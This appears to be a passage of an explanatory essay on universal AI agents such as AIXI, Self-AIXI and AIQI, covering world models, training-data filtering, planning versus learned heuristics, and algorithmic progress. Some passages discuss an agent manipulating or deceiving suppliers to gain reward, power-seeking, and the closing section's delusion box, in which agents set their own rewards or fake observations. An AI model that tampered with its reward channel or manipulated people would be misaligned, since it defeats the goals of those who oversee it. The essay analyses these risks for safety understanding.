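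*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that, like real ones, see only part of the world's state. It also proves that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a model. The assumption that every state stays within reach is the hardest to accept when an agent might do serious harm, since much serious harm is irreversible.

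The theorem is mostly good news for the developer from the first section, who wants a system that knows only chemistry. A system that can reliably carry out long syntheses must contain an accurate model of the reactions involved. The proof doesn't imply that it must also contain a model of people, because its goals don't depend on them. But the theorem also implies that an agent without an accurate model of people can't be close to optimal at a wide range of multi-step goals that depend on how people respond, however good its planning algorithm is.

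But an agent that would fail at many such goals may still succeed at one. The theorem makes broad skill at manipulation unlikely without a model of people, but it doesn't rule out an isolated trick. A system that had learned a single effective fraudulent email could do damage without understanding anybody.

### Limiting the data or limiting the hypotheses

The developer can try to keep the system ignorant of people by controlling what it observes. The developer can also choose a class of hypotheses in which people don't appear, so that the system can't represent them whatever it observes.

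AIXI's prior contains every computable world, including worlds full of people who can be bribed or deceived. It can remain ignorant of which world is real only while its data lack the relevant evidence. Solomonoff's theorem implies that an ideal predictor learns quickly once it has that evidence, so limiting the data only delays this learning until messages from people start to arrive.

Making programs about people a million times less probable does little to stop an ideal predictor from learning about them, since it then needs only about 20 more bits of evidence. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that a prior remains universal under almost any change to the probabilities of programs, so a predictor biased towards chemistry can still learn about everything else.

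Removing the hypotheses completely has a much stronger effect, because Bayes' rule can never raise a weight from zero. The two-coin network, for example, can never settle on 50% for a fair coin, because its training included no fair coins. Its predictions swing between about 10% and 90%, depending on whether heads or tails are ahead. At those extremes it loses about 1.7 bits per toss on average, compared with 1 bit for a steady prediction of 50%.

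A system with a narrow model misinterprets whatever falls outside its model class. If a technician rounds some readings up, a model that contains only molecules and temperatures can represent the pattern only as noise or as the effect of a chemical cause that doesn't exist. It also couldn't follow written instructions. A narrow model may still be very good within its field, as Legg's repetition-finder is, and the developer may not need anything outside that field.

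A class can also look restricted without being so. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite these simple rules, a suitable starting pattern can run any program, so a class that allows every starting pattern on an unlimited grid excludes nothing. By contrast, the suffix trees in MC-AIXI are a restricted class because their maximum depth is fixed.

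### Where a trained network falls between the two

AIXI's prior comes from its formula, and everything it experiences counts as data. A network's prior comes largely from its training data, and the text it reads while running serves as new evidence. Leaving people out of the training data therefore resembles limiting the hypotheses the network can consider. Genewein and colleagues report that, in theory, some prompt can steer a perfectly trained network to a task if and only if that task had some weight in its training.

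The theory doesn't cover how real networks behave outside their training data. The network trained only on text still compressed pictures well. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question whether such successes occur because text and pictures share patterns or because the network's design favours rules that carry over. A developer therefore can't be sure that a network will do badly on material filtered out of its training data. Small networks failed to transfer in this way, which suggests that a filter works more reliably on a small network than on a large one.

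Variety within the subject may also matter. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies transformers that learn to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. Transformers trained on few chains memorise them. Above a threshold of variety, they learn a general method for inferring any chain of that kind, but may lose it as training continues unless the variety also exceeds a second, higher threshold. A very large and varied chemistry collection could likewise teach general inference skills that work on other subjects, even if it contained no facts about them.

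Li and Teng's result gives the filter some support. An approximate predictor may do far worse than the ideal one in environments that were rare in training, so making people rare in the data can hinder it more than it would hinder AIXI. But the result also shows that further training could easily reverse this. Raising a subject's share of the data from one in a million to one in a hundred makes the term η/w 10,000 times smaller for the same η. The filter therefore gives little protection against anyone who can retrain the weights.

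### What chemistry data could reveal

All laboratory records contain some information about people, because people decided what to measure and when. Suppose the dates in the records fall only on weekdays. A program that uses this pattern spreads its predictions over five days instead of seven, which saves about 0.49 bits per date. After 1,000 records it has saved about 485 bits, more than enough to make up for its extra length. An ideal predictor would therefore soon detect that something in the laboratory follows a seven-day cycle.

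The predictor would have far less evidence that there are people who rest at weekends. The rule "no records on days six and seven" predicts the dates just as well as a full account of working life and takes many fewer bits. To favour the longer account, the predictor would need data that the short rule can't explain, such as gaps at public holidays, a change of habits when one chemist replaces another, or comments in the margin. The more of these traces the developer removes, the less evidence there is for the longer account.

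Some traces of people are part of the subject itself. Records of how drugs affect patients describe human bodies, and data on compounds that bind to receptors in the brain may show which substances cause sedation or dependence. A developer who wants a system for designing medicines can't leave all of this data out, and it could be dangerous in other ways even if the system learns nothing about persuasion from it.

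A predictor with unlimited computing power might even infer the laws of quantum mechanics from chemical measurements. Those laws also govern people, but deducing from them how a human mind works would require a vast simulation. And because the laws allow countless different worlds, the predictor couldn't use them alone to work out, for example, which people exist, what language they speak or who can approve a purchase.

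General principles are harder to keep out of a system than specific facts, because they take few bits to state and the system can derive them without evidence. Game theory is mathematics, so a capable reasoner could work out that threats and rewards influence anyone who has goals. It would then understand bargaining in the abstract but lack the names, addresses and shared language it needs to bargain with anyone.

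Physical limits help the developer here. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that is part of its world always has less capacity than that world, whereas AIXI has no such limit. A real network's capacity is limited, so it has to use its weights for whatever reduces its loss most. Saving half a bit on the date is a small gain when the record of a reaction takes thousands of bits to store, and a fact about the chemist's character would usually save even less.

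All this changes if the system can keep learning after training. A chemistry system that places orders and reads the replies gets new evidence about people every day, which no filter on its original training data can control. How much it learns from the replies depends on how well it infers unfamiliar patterns from a few examples, a skill that a large and varied training set tends to develop.

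## What learned policies and value estimates supply

Planning can take too much compute even when the world model is accurate. If an agent can take 10 actions at each step and the world can respond to each in 10 ways, there are 10^20 possible sequences over the next 10 steps. A computer that examined a billion sequences per second would need about 3,200 years to choose one action by full expectimax.

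Learned heuristics can make this tree much smaller. A value estimate predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given point onward, so the planner can stop there instead of continuing to the horizon. Stopping after three steps leaves a million paths. A learned policy proposes a few promising actions, and the planner ignores the rest. Considering two actions out of ten at each step leaves about 10^13 paths over ten steps. Using both methods leaves 8,000 paths.

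These savings help only to the extent that the estimates are accurate. A planner looks for the highest value, so it favours positions whose estimates are too high. If the policy leaves out the best action, a longer search among the others won't find it. With perfect estimates, the agent wouldn't need to search, since it could compare the values of its ten actions and take the action with the highest.

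### How search trains the heuristics

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program published in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its successor MuZero (2020) also learned its own model of each game. Both use a tree search like MC-AIXI's, but add a policy network, which directs the simulations towards promising moves, and a value network, which rates each new position. MC-AIXI instead rates a new position by playing random moves from it up to the horizon.

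The networks in turn learn from the search. Suppose the policy network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search tries that move in 30 of its 50 simulations because it keeps turning out well. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess. Over millions of positions, much of what the search discovers ends up in the weights.

### Chess with the search switched off

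*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) measured how well chess programs play without search. Its tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Networks with search (400 simulations) |
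|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's better network and 440 to Leela's. By the standard Elo formula, each full program would score more than 90% against its own value network.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained transformers to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The transformers learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a transformer predicts the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

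The largest model, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

The transformer rated 2299 in the tournament, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data rated 2711. Doubling the transformer's size from 136 million weights had added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish's search but cannot yet copy it perfectly.

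Stockfish had in effect done the searching before the game. It spent a twentieth of a second on each estimate, about 24 years of computing in total. The transformer's 16 layers may also do some lookahead internally, and a test of playing strength can't rule that out.

### What search contributed to MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the uses of search more carefully. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9 × 9 board. The table shows the median scores when they allowed a full search for some purposes but not others, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the complete MuZero scores 100.

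| Purposes for which the agent searches | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (it looks one step ahead when learning) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Working out what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100 |

An agent that searched throughout its training but not in the test therefore kept about 90% of MuZero's performance. Search during the test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. During training, searching two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

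More search sometimes lowered scores. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations in the test to 625, the median score fell 4.7 points below the standard agent's, possibly because small errors in the learned model accumulated.

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents the real simulator for each task, which is an exact world model. With MuZero's usual search, this raised the median score by only about two points. They then replaced that search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and uses the value network but not the policy network. Performance collapsed, and in Sokoban the agent did far worse than it would have by following its policy network without search. They suggest that the value network was unreliable about actions the policy would rarely choose, so the planner picked actions that the value network overrated.

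A standard planner with an exact model of the world failed because its heuristics didn't suit the way it searched. This result bears directly on whether the planning algorithm is what makes an agent dangerous. The test was small, though, and a planner with far more computing power could look further ahead before relying on an estimate.

Heuristics also limited how well agents handled new situations. In a simplified Pacman, searching with the real simulator helped agents somewhat in mazes they hadn't seen, but they still performed much worse than they would have if trained on those mazes.

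Both studies are now old, and Hamrick and colleagues trained each agent for a single task. Current language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which is another way to use computation to make a decision. Genewein and colleagues expect that more computation for such reasoning will help produce new capabilities. They also find it plausible that reasoning models are already producing training data for their successors. That would resemble MuZero's training, in which slow search finds good actions and the network learns to choose them quickly.

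The chess study includes one language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was trained mainly to predict text and played without a search program. It reached a rating of 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. General text prediction can therefore produce some skill at a planning game, though this model was much weaker than the specialised networks.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

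AIXI has to search because it assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues removed this assumption in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour from its record so far. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would collect by taking that action now and behaving as predicted afterwards. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

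A game with two moves per round shows how this can replace planning. Opening with A gives a reward of 0.6 at the end of the round, whatever the second move is. Opening with B gives a reward of 1 if the second move is C and 0 if it is D. Given these rules, AIXI opens with B because it works backwards from the best second move.

Suppose Self-AIXI also knows the rules, but at first predicts that it is equally likely to play C or D. B then seems to be worth 0.5, so the agent opens with A. If it ever opens with B, it plays C next, which is clearly the better second move. Under the estimate used in MC-AIXI's suffix trees, one such round raises its predicted chance of playing C to 75%. B then seems to be worth 0.75, and the agent opens with B from then on. It reaches AIXI's plan without searching for the best pair of moves.

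Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. Their proof assumes that, on average, the agent would not fall much further short of the optimum after its worst possible action than after the action it takes. Kim and Lee consider this assumption unjustified. They make Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time and prove, without the assumption, that this version comes close to the optimum. In the two-move game, random actions help because an agent that never opens with B never learns that it would play C next.

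Catt and colleagues also compared a working approximation of Self-AIXI with one of AIXI. Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two. But they used Monte Carlo tree search to estimate the values of actions, so the comparison doesn't show how well self-prediction works without search.

### AIQI, which predicts the total reward directly

Self-AIXI still needs a world model to work out what its predicted actions would lead to. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has neither a world model nor a planner. Its hypotheses are rules that take the history and a proposed action and give probabilities for the total discounted reward over the next H steps. AIQI repeats the following steps:

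1. For each available action, combine the hypotheses' predictions, by weight, into an expected total.
2. Choose the action with the highest expected total or, with a small probability, choose at random.
3. Take the action and add it and the resulting percept to the history.
4. When the total that followed an earlier action becomes known, give more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it well.

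The total reward for an action is known only after H steps, so AIQI rotates among several predictors. If H is 3 and there are three predictors, the one it uses at step 10 has learned from the totals for steps 1, 4 and 7. The total for step 7 covers the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, so it has just become available.

In the two-move game, AIQI learns that rounds it opens with B usually bring a total of 1. It doesn't have to predict what it will see or which moves it will make. But if its hypotheses include enough programs, some will predict the total by simulating the environment and the agent's own behaviour.

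Kim and Lee give settings for AIQI, the randomly exploring agent from the second section, that eventually keep its expected future reward within a margin of the optimum chosen by the designer. The settings work in every environment of a given class. On a scale where the maximum is 1, a margin of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9 requires adding up rewards over 66 steps, rounding the totals to at least 1,000 levels, using at least 104 predictors in rotation, and acting at random in at most one step in 1,000.

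The proof proceeds one action at a time. As evidence accumulates, AIQI's predictions about its own behaviour become accurate. So do its predictions about short departures from that behaviour, because random exploration gives every action some chance of being taken. AIQI then takes nearly the best action, given how it will behave later. If changing a single action never gains more than a small amount g, changing the whole plan can't gain more than g/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 10g when γ is 0.9.

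The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. The random actions also never stop, which is dangerous in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from someone else's experience. Suppose its records of the two-move game come from a player who usually follows B with D, so that rounds opened with B bring only 0.3 on average. AIQI would then open with A, because it judges an opening by how the recorded player continued. AIXI would learn from the same records that B followed by C brings 1, and would play those moves, because a planner can combine recorded facts into a course of action that the recorded player rarely or never took.

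### How AIQI performs in practice

Kim and Lee built a working version of AIQI using context-tree weighting, and compared it with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They ran each test eight times and plotted reward against elapsed time. AIQI did better on all three within the limited computing budget, largely because it doesn't use a tree search and so decides much faster.

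The comparison favored AIQI, which had 100,000 steps of experience while MC-AIXI had 10,000, far fewer than it needed in the original Kuhn poker experiments. On the grid, Kim and Lee also cut MC-AIXI's simulations from the original 500 per decision to 40. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. Their results support the claim that predicting totals takes little compute, but they don't show that it leads to better decisions than planning with enough time.

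### Agents that must include themselves

The guarantees for Self-AIXI and AIQI depend on a condition called a grain of truth. Self-AIXI's policy must be among the policies it considers, and one of AIQI's hypotheses must correctly predict the rewards that AIQI's behaviour brings. This condition is hard to meet because the agent's behaviour depends on the whole mixture of hypotheses. Adding a hypothesis that describes the behaviour can change the behaviour and make the hypothesis wrong.

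*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that a reflective oracle can solve this problem. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses these oracles to prove theorems about Self-AIXI, and suggests that human planning may work similarly, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

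No ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, so the guarantees apply to ideal agents, as AIXI's do. Catt and colleagues expect Self-AIXI to still perform well if its policy class contains a policy close to the optimal one, but they leave the detailed analysis to future work.

### Why the absence of planning code is weak evidence of safety

Reading the code that runs the chess transformer would reveal no planning procedure, yet the transformer plays at grandmaster level against humans. MuZero with its search switched off also runs without a planning procedure. Both systems were trained using search, but AIQI has no planner at either stage. Kim and Lee point out that most practical reinforcement learning likewise trains values or policies directly from experience, without a world model.

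In the long run, an agent of this kind may act much like a planner. If Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, then Self-AIXI must eventually gain power in any environment where collecting that much reward requires it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also links Self-AIXI to a drive for empowerment, roughly an agent's ability to influence what happens to it. This argument is more speculative because it relies on a particular reading of the agent's objective and on a term that the original agent lacks.

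Catt and colleagues see some safety advantages in Self-AIXI. It models itself separately from the world, so people could analyse the self-model on its own and more easily verify what the agent will do. They concede that this advantage disappears if the self-model is a black box. They also recommend building such agents with large language models, which are hard to interpret, so a practical version might well lose the advantage.

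Removing the planner still weakens an agent in some cases. AlphaZero and Leela both lost more than 400 points without search, and the chess transformer stayed 412 points below the engine that trained it. AIQI can miss a plan that AIXI would put together from the same records. But anyone with the weights can add search later. A safety test of Leela's value network alone would have missed the 440 points that 400 simulations add, so developers who release weights should test them with a planner attached.

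The need for suitable heuristics gives the chemistry developer from the first section some help. Policy and value networks trained only on syntheses have not been trained to evaluate ways of deceiving a supplier. The MuZero experiments suggest that a planner relying on these networks would be bad at deception, even with a good model of the supplier. But if the system earns reward by placing orders and keeps learning from the results, it could learn which messages tend to be followed by more reward, and so become manipulative without a planner or any explicit model of people.

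## How far computing power and better algorithms replace each other

Developers can improve a learned model or heuristic by training it with more compute or a better method. If compute and better methods can replace each other, a published algorithm that is harmless today could become dangerous once compute is cheap enough.

### What compute buys and what an algorithm saves

With a fixed training method, more compute brings steady but diminishing gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers on text with varying amounts of compute. They subtracted the part of the loss that they estimated no model could remove, and found that the rest shrank as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of this avoidable loss, and halving it requires about 1,700 times as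 much.

A better algorithm reaches the same result with less compute. If it needs a tenth as much, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains that researchers often multiply this gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute", so an algorithm that is ten times as efficient counts the same as ten times as many chips.

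This works only if the algorithm's gain is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which it is not, where capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. With a quality of 10 and a compute of 100, capability is 1,000. Raising quality to 100 raises capability to 10,000, but raising quality further adds nothing unless compute also grows.

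### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on compute is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a co-founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that rely on computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers build in their knowledge of a subject because it helps within the length of a typical project, but over a longer period compute becomes far cheaper and general methods overtake the specialised ones.

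Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives several examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers were trying to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, but its programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

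Sutton recommends search and learning because they keep improving as compute grows, so his lesson is about which algorithms to choose. He doesn't claim that algorithms are unimportant. The lesson gives little support to AIXI, even though AIXI builds in almost no knowledge and searches everything, because its bounded version, AIXItl, gains very little from cheaper compute.

One objection is that chess and Go have exact rules and allow unlimited practice on a computer. The economist Brad DeLong accepts the historical pattern but asks where it stops (DeLong 2025, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*). A chemistry system, for example, may have to wait a day for a reaction to finish, however fast its processor is.

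Evidence about training data also fits the lesson poorly, because human knowledge can improve models through the text they are trained on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

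Sutton could fairly reply that developers often select this text with trained classifiers, which is itself a use of learning. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on model design. They think it mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, and that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

Sutton no longer thinks that current methods plus more compute are enough. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls today's deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas. His new company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts.

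### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) provides the standard figure: for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, so that even models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, it uses three families of Meta's Llama models, assuming that the models within each family differ in size but share the same training method.

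On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised a Llama model's capability by 0.168. Among leading models, capability also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what compute explained. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The slope of 0.168 rests on only 12 models, and because it appears in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50, so their data are compatible with almost no progress.

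The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, published the higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper uses a simpler method. It picks a test score, finds each model that reached the score with less training compute than any before it, and fits a line through those models. Repeating this for different scores gives a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60. After considering other research, the author expects a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200.

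Each line is based on at most eight models, and the separate estimates range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year. MIRI's post describes how using so few models can mislead. One line starts with xAI's Grok 3, but about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, even though algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. A critic suggested that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were responsible for the high estimate. Repeating the analysis without them left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim.

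The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's measures catching up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has achieved it. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled, while MIRI includes them.

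Both methods also count only training compute, so they miss the extra compute that models use for each answer when they reason at length. Developers may train models specifically for popular benchmarks, which would raise scores faster than general ability.

How important algorithms seem also depends on the target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, which makes algorithms seem unimportant. If the target is hard, early models might need unlimited compute to reach it, and algorithms then seem to explain almost all the progress.

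Epoch AI's best guess for the yearly gain across all training is a factor of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but several different methods point to a large gain.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A factor of 3 a year compounds to about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 at this scale. Adding other improvements reported in the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

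The rest of the gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with increasing amounts of compute, the transformer's advantage grew. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage.

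A better division of compute between model size and training data, which DeepMind published in 2022 under the name Chinchilla, contributes a factor of 3.7 at that scale. The remaining improvements contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together with the transformer's gain, these factors come to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that total.

On this account, most of the measured progress came from two ideas that became more valuable as training budgets grew. The 2024 study had treated this dependence on scale as negligible. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as training budgets rise, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The same models therefore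 show either rapid progress or none, depending on the baseline.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the trend is extrapolated to a scale about five orders of magnitude larger. A small error in the slope would change the result considerably. Scale also can't explain all progress. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

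If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers have gained much less from published algorithms than large ones. They estimate that for a developer with a budget of 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency by a factor of only 20, compared with a factor of 32 over ten years from Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips.

### Two hundred lines and a billion dollars

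In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a complete program for training and running a language model in 200 lines of Python. He says in *microgpt* that the file contains the full algorithm and that "Everything else is just efficiency". The program trains a network of 4,192 weights on a list of names, and after about a minute on a laptop the network can invent plausible new ones.

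By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. A laptop performing a trillion operations a second would take about 16 million years to do that many. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) gives a rental price of about $24 an hour for a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At that price, renting enough chips to train Grok 4 would cost about a billion dollars if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

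Besides efficiency, the 200 lines leave out other things a company needs to train a leading model, including a huge collection of good text, further training to make the model useful, and ways to keep a very large run stable. Some of this is not public, but the core method is, and anyone with a laptop can run it.

The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls quickly. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, cost about $43,000 to train. In October 2025 nanochat, another of Karpathy's programs, with about 8,000 lines of code, took about 12 hours on the rented machine to train a model slightly better than GPT-2. By February 2026 it could train a model that matched GPT-2 in three hours, for $73.

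Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how this 600-fold saving over seven years might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |

Byrnes stresses that he is not an expert and offers these numbers only as a plausibility check. He thinks learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the transformer. This fits the small gains from model design found by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han. He also argues that tuning software to hardware can't keep giving large savings forever, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

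### Using compute to find algorithms

Compute also helps researchers discover algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that helps only at large scale may look unimportant in a small test, so someone has to pay for a large test to recognise it. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers would not have had most of the clever ideas in AI if the price of compute had stayed the same, because those ideas came from trial and error.

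A machine can do some of this trial and error. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a learning rule, which determines how an agent changes its policy and predictions after each experience. Researchers normally design such rules by hand. In this study, a neural network supplied the rule, and a population of agents used it to learn many games. The search adjusted the network so that agents using its rule would collect more reward.

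The discovered rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It also outperformed several leading hand-designed algorithms on other tests that the search had not used.

The final search took about 600 million steps of play per game, or 34 billion in total. Three ordinary experiments on the full set of games would take roughly as many, so the search used little computing power by the standards of a large laboratory. The total doesn't include the work of developing the search method, and people still chose the games and decided what information the rule could use.

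Unlike AIXI's formula, the resulting rule is stored in a network's weights, and nobody could write it on one line or derive it from general principles. Compute can therefore produce algorithms that are harder to rediscover than textbook ones but easy to copy once someone publishes the weights.

### When a public algorithm becomes dangerous later

A short public algorithm can become dangerous without changing if extra compute makes it substantially more capable, the price of compute keeps falling, and suitable data or a simulator is available. Extra compute does make transformers substantially more capable. The compute needed to train one is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so a hundred times as much compute can train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

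Genewein and colleagues report that the compute a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. They also estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

The uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes a large difference to how quickly training gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today. The table shows how long the cost would take to fall to $1 million if hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithms and data improve at the rates in Epoch AI's range.

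| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Years until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1.6 |

The shortest times may not apply to someone who has only the published algorithm. The highest estimates include distillation, which requires access to a model that already has the capability. If much of the gain appears only at large scale, a developer with a small budget will also benefit less.

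AIXI doesn't fit this pattern. No computer can run the exact formula, and the compute AIXItl needs doubles with each extra bit of program length. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, a fixed budget lets AIXItl search programs one bit longer about every 20 months. Adding 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, would take about 1,700 years, even if chips could keep improving for that long.

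Someone might still find a way to get similar results with much less computation. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) reports that the first algorithm for a problem is often a brute-force method that researchers later improve on, though these improvements have become less common since the 1970s. Any danger would then come from the new algorithm, which people would first have to discover.

The planner in MC-AIXI is a better candidate for the source of danger than AIXI itself, because it can use any suitable predictor, and good predictors need less computing power every year.

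Better training methods also weaken one of the safeguards available to the chemistry developer from the first section, rationing the system's compute, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable system. Based on Epoch AI's range of estimates, the developer would have to cut training compute by between 50% and 98% each year to keep capability constant.

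## How an agent built on this formula would do harm

AIXI maximises the reward numbers it receives. People send those rewards to get something else, such as a cure or a stronger alloy, but an agent that could set its own rewards would no longer need to provide what they want. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Later papers worked out when such an agent would do this and what it would do next.

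### Agents that can edit their own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) adds a device called a delusion box to the usual loop of actions and percepts. Everything the environment sends passes through the box before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts. One goes to the environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on the incoming observation. At first the box changes nothing. The box represents any way a real agent might alter its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

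Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but have different objectives.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in its percepts | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Fakes the observations if that is quicker |
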